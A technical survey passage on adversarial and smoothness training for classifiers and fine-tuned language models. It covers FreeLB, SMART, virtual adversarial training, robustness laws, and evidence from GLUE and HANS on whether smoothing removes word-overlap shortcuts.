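Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this margin into the loss for logistic regression. With labels written as above and a constant b added to the score, training against the maximum-norm attack minimises the average of:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

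Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but it is inside the logarithm and fades when the margin is large. In the example, the attack raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.20. Doubling the weights to (4, 2) doubles the margin after the attack to 3 and brings the loss back to 0.05. Adversarial training therefore penalises larger weights only when the margin is held fixed. If the model can classify every perturbed example correctly, it can reduce the loss by scaling up all the weights, which makes the score steeper without moving the decision boundary. The boundary depends on the ratio of the margin to the dual norm, which is the distance from x to the boundary. In this example, that distance is 1 under the maximum norm.

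The penalty is larger for rules that combine many weak cues than for rules that use a few strong ones. Suppose a classifier has one strong feature with value 1 and weight 1, and a hundred weak features that each have value 0.1 and weight 0.1. The strong feature contributes 1 to the margin, and the weak features together contribute another 1. If an attacker can change every feature by 0.2, the strong feature's contribution falls by 0.2 and the weak features' combined contribution falls by 2, so the margin falls from 2 to −0.2. Without the weak features, the margin would fall only from 1 to 0.8. Adversarial training therefore favours dropping the weak cues, whether they are superficial or valid.

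For regression, where the model predicts a number, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out the effect in detail. If β is the vector of weights and δ is now the attacker's budget, the worst-case squared error on an example is:

(|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖\*)²

On medical data from 442 diabetes patients, training against maximum-norm attacks gave almost the same weights as the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. Training against Euclidean attacks gave results similar to ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. When the model has more parameters than examples and the limit on attack size, δ, is small enough, adversarial training gives the smallest weights, measured by the dual norm, that fit the data exactly. When δ is large enough, it sets every weight to zero, so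 the model is perfectly smooth but ignores its input. For a single example, this happens once δ reaches the size of the input, because the attacker can then erase the input completely.

A deep network is approximately linear within a small enough region, so an attack of small size ε raises the loss at an input x by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient at x. Adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack, so it flattens the loss around each training example. It does not push the loss to be flat outside the perturbation set.

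### Penalising errors or penalising change

PGD training minimises the loss on the perturbed input, using the original label. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, adapted this to language models by perturbing the token embeddings during fine-tuning. Ordinary PGD needs K passes forwards and backwards through the network to find a perturbation, which can make training about ten times slower. Each of those passes can also produce a gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the parameters once, which approximately minimises:

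min_θ E [ (1/K) Σ_{t=0}^{K−1} max_{δ_t∈I_t} L(f_θ(X + δ_t), y) ]

X is the sequence of embeddings and f_θ is the model. I_t contains the perturbations that are within distance αt of the random starting point and have size at most ε. I_0 contains only the starting point, so the average covers one randomly perturbed input and a series of increasingly adversarial ones. If training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the method keeps the same parts off throughout the search so that every step attacks the same network.

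Another approach leaves the ordinary loss in place and adds a penalty for any change in the output. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used this objective to fine-tune language models:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i) + λ R(θ)

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i max_{‖x̃_i − x_i‖≤ε} [ KL(f(x̃_i; θ) ‖ f(x_i; θ)) + KL(f(x_i; θ) ‖ f(x̃_i; θ)) ]

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, x_i is the embedded input, x̃_i is its perturbed version, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is different in each direction, so the formula adds both. If a perturbation moves the probability of one of two answers from 0.8 to 0.5, the two divergences are about 0.19 and 0.22, and the penalty is about 0.42. SMART also limits how far each update moves the model's outputs from those of its recent versions, so gains from the full method don't come from input smoothness alone.

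SMART's penalty closely resembles the one that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) developed for image classifiers in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their penalty uses the KL divergence in one direction and treats the model's current output on the clean input as a fixed target. Neither penalty uses the label y, so both can be computed on unlabelled data.

The drawback is that R doesn't penalize a model whose output is smooth but wrong. Suppose a model relies on word overlap and gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for a premise that doesn't entail the hypothesis. If it gives the same 0.9 throughout the perturbation set, R is zero for that example. The loss on a perturbed input would still be about 2.3, because the right answer has a probability of only 0.1. Only the ordinary loss on labelled examples can correct such a rule, and a heavy smoothness penalty can work against that loss.

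Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, saw what looks like this competition when they classified short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. They had about 9,600 labelled training sentences and nearly eight million unlabelled reviews. Adversarial training on the labelled examples lowered the error rate from the baseline's 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training alone raised it to 19.1%. They suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on the labelled examples. Combining both methods gave the lowest error rate, 16.6%.

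The two objectives also differ in where the search can start. The loss on a labelled example normally has a useful gradient at the original input, x. The divergence at x compares the model's output with itself, so it is zero. Zero is its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and a search that started at x would never move. SMART therefore starts by adding Gaussian noise to x. Miyato and colleagues also start from a random direction, compute the gradient a tiny distance along it, and use that gradient as the new direction. Repeating this step finds the direction in which the output changes fastest, though doing it once was enough in their experiments.

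### Perturbing text, embeddings or hidden states

For images, adding a small δ to the input gives another image. For language, researchers must choose which representation to change:

| What changes | What the search can reach | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Real prompts, including ones with more words or a different order | Running the model on many candidates and checking that the right answer hasn't changed | No small continuous steps |
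| Embeddings | Points around the original token vectors, most of which match no token | About one forward and backward pass per search step | The number of tokens stays fixed |
| Hidden states | Internal states near the original one, including some that no prompt produces | Search steps through only the layers above the perturbation | Distance has no fixed meaning, and the model can rescale its states |

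Changing the words or characters in a text produces inputs that a user could send, but it can also change the right answer. Zhu and colleagues noted that because a word's meaning depends on its context, it was unclear how to avoid this without having people check the results. They perturbed embeddings instead, to get the effects of adversarial training without having to write adversarial sentences.

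An embedding attack can make changes at each token position that no text can, which is why they also described it as strictly stronger than a text attack. But a ball of radius ε may be too small to contain any other token's embedding. It also can't contain a sequence with a different number of tokens, because subtracting one sequence from the other isn't defined. So the ball around "The judge was paid by the actor" excludes the paraphrase "The actor paid the judge", and the ball around "Hotwire a car" split into four tokens excludes the same text split into seven. Robustness throughout the ball around one version doesn't guarantee anything about the other.

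Making the ball larger creates a different problem, because words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings. Suppose "good" has the two-dimensional embedding (1, 0), "bad" has (0.9, 0.3) and "superb" has (0.6, −0.5). The distance from "good" is 0.32 for "bad" and 0.64 for "superb", so any ball around "good" that includes "superb" also includes "bad". In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "good" was the fourth-nearest neighbour of "bad", probably because both words can describe the same nouns.

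Adversarial training partly corrected this. If a small change to an embedding can turn "good" into "bad", the model can't classify reviews correctly throughout the perturbation set, so training tends to move the two words apart. "Good" fell to 36th among the neighbours of "bad", and the cosine distance between them rose from 0.361 to 0.463. In this case, the labels made distance in the model's representation follow meaning more closely. But the labels concerned sentiment, so there is no reason to expect the same effect for distinctions unrelated to sentiment.

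A model can also resist a perturbation of fixed size by making its embeddings larger, since a change of 0.1 matters less to a vector of length 100 than to one of length 1. The same study normalised the embeddings to prevent this. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar problem when they perturbed hidden layers, because networks whose hidden units had no upper limit made those units' activations very large. For such networks, perturbing the input usually worked better, although earlier work on a different kind of network had obtained its best results by perturbing hidden layers.

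Miyato and colleagues presented their method as a way to improve generalisation rather than as a defence, because a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word and an outside attacker can't normally edit embeddings. Later researchers have also perturbed hidden states to imitate the effect of paraphrases and to make safety training harder to circumvent. For both purposes, they need to show that robustness to internal changes carries over to real prompts.

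### Random noise

Adding random noise can also smooth a model, and it takes less computation than searching for the worst change. In the linear example with w = (2, 1), randomly adding or subtracting 0.5 from each feature changes the margin by −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 or +1.5. The noise raises the margin as often as it lowers it, and the average change is zero.

The gap between the effect of a random change and that of the worst change grows with the number of features. With n equal weights of size m, a random change of ±ε to every feature typically moves the score by about εm√n, while the worst change moves it by εmn. For 10,000 features, the worst case is therefore about 100 times the typical one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two kinds of noise. These networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, close to the 89.4%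 for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Luo (2025) notes in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case. Random noise mainly controls the average. Miyato and colleagues show that, for small perturbations, virtual adversarial training penalises the curvature of the divergence in its steepest direction, while random noise penalises the sum of the curvatures in all directions. That sum can be low even when one direction is very steep.

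Noise can nevertheless improve ordinary accuracy. On film reviews from IMDB, Miyato and colleagues measured these error rates:

| Training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Noise, labelled examples | 7.20% |
| Noise, labelled and unlabelled examples | 6.78% |
| Adversarial, labelled examples | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial, labelled and unlabelled examples | 5.91% |

With unlabelled reviews included, noise achieved about 40% of the improvement of virtual adversarial training without the cost of a search.

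How the training uses the noise also matters. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, point out a flaw in the simplest method, which adds noise to the input and trains on the original label. For squared error, this acts as a penalty on the slope of the function plus a term that depends on its curvature and on the current error. The curvature term can be negative, so it can reward a sharply curved function. Their method instead adds noise z at layer b and penalises the change it causes in every layer r from there to the last layer, M:

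R = Σ_{r=b}^{M} λ_r ‖f_r(x) − f_r(x + z)‖²

Each term is a squared difference, so it can't be negative. NEFTune, a later and simpler method, adds random noise to the embeddings during instruction fine-tuning and keeps the ordinary loss.

Hua, Li and colleagues injected noise with 5% of the input's magnitude into a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa-Large. The noise's effect shrank quickly in the lower layers but became erratic in some higher ones, which motivated a layer-by-layer penalty. Fine-tuned versions that were less affected by the noise also tended to be more accurate, although this correlation doesn't show that stability caused the accuracy. In a second version of the method, they restricted the noise to directions that lead from an input towards its nearest neighbours. This makes the perturbed points look more like real data, but a neighbour can have the opposite label, as "good"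 and "bad" show.

### Variants chosen in advance

Consistency training uses a list of variants instead of a ball. The list V(x) might contain paraphrases of a prompt, different layouts, or different tokenisations. A general form of the objective is:

min_θ E [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · mean_{x′∈V(x)} D(p_θ̂(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x′)) ]

D is a divergence between output distributions, and θ̂ is a copy of the parameters that stays fixed during the update, so training moves the output on the variant towards the output on the original prompt. If the copy were not fixed, training could also move the output on the original prompt towards the output on the variant, which would make a good answer to the original prompt worse.

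The list of variants can include changes that are very large in embedding space, such as a complete rewording, and leave out small changes that alter the meaning, such as deleting "not". This solves much of the problem of matching a ball in embedding space to a set of paraphrases, but the training doesn't directly constrain the model's behaviour on kinds of variant missing from the list.

The average can also be small even when one variant diverges a lot. If nine variants of a prompt give the same output as the original and the tenth has a divergence of 0.42, the average is only 0.042. Replacing the mean with a maximum would concentrate all the training on the tenth variant, and the method would then be virtual adversarial training with a finite perturbation set. Using the maximum takes more computation per update, since the model must process every variant to find the worst. It is also riskier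 if one "paraphrase" in the list changes the meaning, because that variant is likely to have the largest divergence and training would select it repeatedly.

Training on chosen variants of an example can complement searching for the worst-case change to it. In image classification, Miyato and colleagues combined virtual adversarial training with shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, and concluded that the two methods' effects overlapped little. If the same holds for language, a model could be trained on paraphrases and also smoothed around each one.

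### Smoothness requires capacity

Separating a region around each training example can require a more complex boundary than separating the examples alone. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could classify digits accurately after ordinary training, but gave the same answer to every image after PGD training. Like the regression model with all its weights at zero, they were robust because they ignored the input. Larger networks could be both accurate and robust.

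Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general limit of this kind. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples with d-dimensional inputs. If it fits them better than the noise in the labels should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies, up to logarithmic factors:

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and ε is how far the average squared training error falls below σ². The theorem assumes independent examples, noisy labels, parameters of bounded size, and an output that changes smoothly with the parameters. It also requires isoperimetry, which means any smooth function of the input takes nearly the same value on almost all the data when d is large. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions,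 even though a mixture may not have the property itself.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Because of isoperimetry, this function is nearly constant on the d-dimensional data, and the chance that it fits n partly random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p). Ignoring constants, a model with a million parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10 to fit a million examples of dimension 100, while a model with 100 million parameters could have one of about 1.

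This lower bound is close to the best possible. For typical data of this kind, Bubeck and Sellke place a small bump at each example to construct a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits them all. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find a smooth function in a large model, and it doesn't cover models that stop training before they fit the noise. It also concerns only the worst case, since a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared gradient and still be very steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with experiments "highly speculative". For handwritten digits, they estimate that a robust model needs between 1 and 10 million parameters, while published robust networks had between 0.2 and 3 million.

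Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, later extended the law to models with several outputs and to a family of losses that includes squared error and the KL divergence. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, without the extra factor of d.

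The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of smoothness for a classifier that outputs only a label, because multiplying its internal scores by 100 makes them 100 times steeper without changing any answer. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier gives a different answer. They consider a classifier from a finite family of e^p functions, where p is at least n, that fits the training data substantially better than any member of the family can do on new data. They prove that when d is large, the upper limit on this classifier's stability is proportional to √(p/(nd)). If p is close to n, the limit is proportional to 1/√d, so most high-dimensional inputs are close to a boundary. Keeping stability constant as d grows requires p of order nd.

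This theorem covers two-class problems with isoperimetric data and extends to more classes. It requires mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the decision regions. It allows discontinuous classifiers, such as networks with rounded weights, but for infinite families it requires a different measure and Lipschitz score functions. In experiments on two image datasets, wider networks were more stable.

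Low adversarial loss on the training data doesn't guarantee low adversarial loss on new data either. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this gap to the law of robustness for bounded Lipschitz functions and squared error. If R is the ordinary training error and ρ is the attack radius, they show that:

adversarial test error − adversarial training error ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

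Suppose the label noise σ² is 0.25, the training error is 0.04, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1. The gap is then at least 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16. So even a smooth function that fits noise will look more robust in training than it is. In Miyato and colleagues' text experiments, the model trained adversarially on the labelled reviews eventually overfitted in this way and became worse at resisting perturbations of test reviews.

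More and colleagues also find that an earlier lower bound on L for arbitrary data, which grows as n^(1/d), keeps the same order when they account for adversarial error. The bound does depend on the attack radius when they consider only functions with small error. The general bound is weak for high-dimensional data. With a billion examples and d = 1,000, n^(1/d) is only about 1.02.

These theorems measure distance between vectors, mostly in a straight line, and none of them covers how a language model responds to paraphrases. The strongest ones also require isoperimetry, which nobody has established for text embeddings. Von Berg and colleagues suggest, in a remark rather than a theorem, that their framework suits transformers, the networks behind most language models, because self-attention, a transformer's main operation, is not Lipschitz in general. They also argue that language models have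 enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly. That is plausible for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but less so for pretraining, which often uses many more tokens than the model has parameters. The results give a reason to expect that small models will rarely be both accurate and smooth, but they don't predict how large a language model must be for its output to stay the same when the wording changes.

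## Did smoothing fine-tuned models improve generalisation and remove shortcuts?

Most of the evidence on this question dates from 2019 to 2023. Researchers fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, language models with roughly 110 to 360 million parameters, to classify sentences or pairs of sentences. Current models are far larger and usually write out their answers. The old experiments are still useful because other researchers tested the same models for reliance on word overlap, a known shortcut. This lets us compare the effect of smoothing on ordinary accuracy with the changes in training that weakened the shortcut.

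### Gains on standard tests

GLUE, the usual benchmark of the time, averages scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhu and colleagues reported that FreeLB, which trains a model on adversarially perturbed embeddings, raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised RoBERTa-large's score from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble of seven models for each task. RoBERTa was already above the human baseline of 87.1, so it had little room to improve.

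Jiang and colleagues got their largest improvement on RTE, a small entailment dataset, where SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Both methods tended to help most on small datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | BERT-base, then with SMART | RoBERTa-large, then with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 2,500 | 63.5, 71.2 | 86.6, 88.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 84.1, 87.7 | 90.9, 91.4 |
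| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,500 | 54.7, 59.1 | 68.0, 71.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 92.9, 93.0 | 96.4, 96.8 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 364,000 | 90.9, 91.5 | 92.2, 92.6 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 393,000 | 84.5, 85.6 | 90.2, 90.6 |

CoLA's scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting. A model with 110 million parameters can fit 2,500 examples in many ways, some of which depend on accidental features of those examples. A smoothness penalty discourages functions that fit an example but change sharply near it. With 393,000 examples, the data already rule out many of these functions, so the penalty helps less.

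Limiting how far each update moves the model's outputs also helped. SMART reached 70.8% on RTE with this limit alone and 71.2% with its smoothness penalty alone, so either part gave nearly all of the improvement. The penalty mattered more than the limit on MNLI, where SMART reached 85.4% with the penalty alone and 84.8% with the limit alone, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

On RTE, extra data helped more than smoothing. Training on several tasks at once raised accuracy to 79.1%, and adding SMART raised it to 81.2%. On MRPC, training on several tasks added only 0.2 points to BERT's F1 score, which balances missed paraphrases against false ones, while SMART alone added 2.3 points. With only 549 training examples from SNLI, another entailment dataset, BERT scored 52.5%, while a model first trained on several related tasks scored 82.1%. SMART added another 0.6 points.

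Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their more accurate models were smoother. For development examples that every model classified correctly, they searched for the small embedding change that raised the loss most. The table gives the median rise in loss, in units of 0.0001, followed by the model's score on the whole development set:

| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.1 (86.7) | 4.7 (87.4) | 3.0 (89.2) |
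| CoLA | 6.1 (69.9) | 128.2 (70.8) | 1.4 (71.4) |
| MRPC | 102 (91.7) | 57 (91.2) | 36 (91.2) |

FreeLB gave the smoothest model in each comparison, judged by how much the loss rose when inputs were perturbed. The FreeLB paper considered this consistent with the method's better accuracy, but smoother models did not always score higher. On CoLA, the loss rose about 20 times as much for the PGD model as for the ordinary one, yet the PGD model scored higher. On MRPC, FreeLB cut the rise in loss by almost two thirds, but accuracy fell slightly.

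### Adversarial training during pretraining

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) moved the smoothness penalty from fine-tuning to pretraining. BERT learns from unlabelled text by predicting masked words. Several words may fit a gap equally well, so the original word is a noisy label. Their method, ALUM, therefore penalises changes in the model's predictions under embedding perturbations, as SMART does, instead of training the model to predict the original word at every perturbed point.

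They pretrained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and with the penalty for another 500,000. For comparison, they trained one ordinary model for the same million steps and another for 1.6 million, which took about as long as ALUM. All three then had ordinary fine-tuning:

| Test | Ordinary, 1 million steps | Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (finding answers in a passage) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
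| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD (passages with a distracting sentence) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| ANLI (entailment examples written to fool models) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which here gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. About half of ALUM's gain on SQuAD 1.1 would have come from longer training alone, but ALUM beat the model trained for the same amount of time on every test in the table.

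RoBERTa had already seen about ten times as much text as BERT, and another 100,000 steps of ordinary training raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9%. Preventing overfitting to a small labelled dataset can't fully explain these results, since the smoothing used gigabytes of unlabelled text. Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than edited text does, but they leave the theory to future work.

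### Perturbing embeddings or perturbing text

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods of training a small BERT model to classify sentiment. They trained the model on film reviews from IMDB or from MR, a set of shorter reviews, then tested it on reviews from the same source and on Yelp reviews of businesses.

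Two of the methods, back-translation and SSMBA, added altered copies of the training texts without any adversarial search. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill them in. Three others, A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, searched during training for word substitutions that caused the current model to make errors. The last two, PGD-AT and LDS, perturbed embeddings. PGD-AT trains on the perturbed embedding with the original label, while LDS penalises any change in the output, much as SMART does.

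To measure robustness, they attacked each model with four programs that substitute words, and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. Lower rates are better:

| Training | IMDB accuracy | IMDB-trained, on Yelp | MR accuracy | MR-trained, on Yelp | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 79 |
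| SSMBA | 93.49 | 91.17 | 85.24 | 87.72 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 113 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 211 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 1,601 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 49.2 | 57.2 | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 1,495 |
| LDS | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 163 |
| PGD-AT | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 158 |

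Embedding perturbations helped accuracy more than changes to the text did, but helped robustness less. PGD-AT improved all four accuracy figures, though by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. LDS did well on three of them but lost more than five points when the model trained on MR was tested on Yelp. Adversarial word substitution reduced accuracy throughout, by as much as 6.7 points on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some substitutions changed a text's sentiment but not its training label, which taught the model wrong answers.

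They conclude that adversarial changes to the text improve robustness more than ordinary augmentation does. The table only partly supports this, because back-translation had the lowest attack success on IMDB and nearly matched the adversarial methods on MR, in a fraction of the time. They attribute its strong result on IMDB to the length of the reviews, which makes good and varied translations easier to produce.

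The results for individual attacks are less uniform than the averages. These are the success rates on IMDB, then MR:

| Attack | Ordinary | Back-translation | A2T-MLM | LDS | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6, 82.1 | 45.9, 72.8 | 65.3, 79.7 | 91.5, 88.6 | 94.7, 87.8 |
| A2T | 59.5, 33.8 | 36.4, 30.4 | 43.7, 30.8 | 56.9, 22.3 | 43.0, 20.9 |
| BAE | 68.8, 52.1 | 41.4, 47.1 | 52.5, 45.5 | 66.5, 55.3 | 61.0, 52.9 |
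| PSO | 46.4, 79.8 | 42.8, 75.6 | 35.4, 72.7 | 70.8, 79.8 | 66.2, 80.7 |

PGD-AT made A2T much less successful and TextFooler more successful. A2T uses the gradient of the loss to choose which word to replace, whereas TextFooler removes words one at a time and measures how the model's score changes. Training on embedding perturbations flattens the loss near each example, so the gradient may have become less reliable for finding vulnerable words while the words themselves stayed vulnerable. If so, part of the apparent robustness to A2T comes from how that attack chooses words.

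To explain the difference between PGD-AT and LDS, the same study used a regression model with one weight, y = θx + noise. For a fixed perturbation δ, the best estimates of θ are:

| Method | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | Σxy / Σx² |
| PGD-AT | Σ(2xy + yδ) / Σ(x² + (x + δ)²) |
| LDS | Σxy / Σ(x² + δ²) |

LDS adds δ² only to the denominator of the slope estimate, so it always pulls the estimate towards zero. In PGD-AT, δ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and its effects partly cancel. For the points (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) with δ = 0.5, least squares gives the true slope of 0.5, PGD-AT gives 0.44 and LDS gives 0.40.

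Altinisik and colleagues then trained a single neuron 25 times at each of two noise levels, with a true weight of 0.5. PGD-AT's estimates varied less between runs at both levels, while LDS's were closer to the true weight when there was more noise. The researchers treat low variation as a sign of robustness, so they expected PGD-AT to be more robust. But variation between training runs is different from resistance to changed inputs. A model with one input also has no shortcut to learn, so the experiment can explain shrinkage but not which features a language model uses.

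Their neuron analysis addresses that question more directly. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, found the neurons most associated with each label, and checked whether the words that activated those neurons most had that label. The share of matching words was higher after PGD-AT than after ordinary training for six of the eight labels shown. It rose from 13% to 60% for adjectives and from 40% to 90% for third-person singular verbs, but fell from 90% to 60% for adverbs and from 100% to zero for past-tense verbs. Each share was based on 5 to 15 words.

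They also predicted the labels from only the ten highest-ranked neurons. Accuracy was 34.2% for the ordinary model, 35.3% for PGD-AT and 38.6% for LDS, so PGD-AT improved less than LDS even though it generalised best on sentiment. They concluded that more specialised neurons explain the better generalisation. The evidence for this is weak, because the neurons came from models trained on a different task and the results vary widely between labels.

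### HANS, a test of the word-overlap rule

None of these benchmarks shows whether a model has stopped using a particular shortcut. McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for three shortcuts in entailment, using 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates:

| Rule | Example where it fails |
|---|---|
| A premise entails anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
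| A premise entails any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| A premise entails every complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

Each rule gives the correct answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the other half. A model that always follows the rules therefore scores 50%, the same as chance.

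Models with nearly equal ordinary scores can differ greatly on this test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On word-overlap examples where the rule fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

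This category varied the most, but examples where the rule about unbroken sequences fails were harder, with an average of only 5%. The runs therefore consistently showed that the training data favoured shallow rules, but differed widely in how strictly they applied the first rule.

A one-point gain on MNLI is therefore almost no evidence about word overlap, since runs differed by that much by chance. A single HANS score for a smoothed model would not settle the question either. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the averages of five ordinary and five smoothed runs would have a standard error of about 7.6 points.

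The shortcut may also cause fewer errors in practice than HANS scores suggest. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* used constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared HANS with examples from MNLI's development set whose premises contained over 80% of the hypothesis's words. On non-entailment examples, models scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI examples. Some of the failures on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar.

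### Training that weakened the rule

Adding counterexamples to the training data had the clearest effect. In their original study, McCoy and colleagues retrained models on MNLI plus 30,000 examples (about 8% of MNLI's size) built like those in HANS. Performance improved greatly on HANS and on the short examples in a separate test of word overlap, but only modestly on that test's longer examples.

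Min and colleagues showed that far fewer examples could work. They swapped the subject and object of MNLI sentences and used each original as the premise for its swapped version, labelled as not entailed. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 such pairs raised accuracy on the word-overlap examples where the rule fails from 28% to 73%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. With only 405 pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI's size, accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS reached 100%.

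The improvement spread to constructions missing from the added data. Accuracy on examples with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", rose from 41% to 89%. Min and colleagues infer that BERT already represented much of the relevant syntax but hadn't learned enough from MNLI about how to use it for this task. But accuracy on passives rose only from 1% to 13%, so BERT may have represented them poorly. Shuffling the words of both sentences and attaching a random label didn't help, so showing the model that word order can vary was not enough.

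The swaps lowered accuracy on examples where word overlap gives the right answer. In the best model, accuracy became similar whether the word-overlap rule was right or wrong, as one would expect if the model no longer followed it.

Even without additions, MNLI contains some evidence against the rule. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 non-entailment examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* counted 261, presumably because it matched words differently. To test whether these few examples mattered, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment examples in order of overlap, highest first. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random made little difference.

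The counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off would therefore miss much of the improvement on HANS. A fair test of smoothing also needs an ordinary model trained for just as long, because otherwise a gain from extra passes could be mistaken for a gain from smoothness.

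Some counterexamples are harder to learn from than others. QQP, a dataset of question pairs, has 247 pairs that contain exactly the same words but aren't paraphrases. Yet BERT scored only 36.1% on the PAWS test built from QQP, where the pairs are similar to these. When Tu and colleagues trained models on 11,990 examples each from HANS and PAWS, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex.

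Developers can also give more weight to counterexamples already in the training data. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) trained BERT on all of MNLI, then again on 63,390 examples that a simple bag-of-words model never learned, or learned and then forgot. HANS accuracy rose by about 8 points to 70.5%, while further training on the same number of random examples hardly changed it.

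Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, had a second, small network choose the weight of each example during training:

min_θ max_φ Σ_i g_φ(x_i, y_i) · ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

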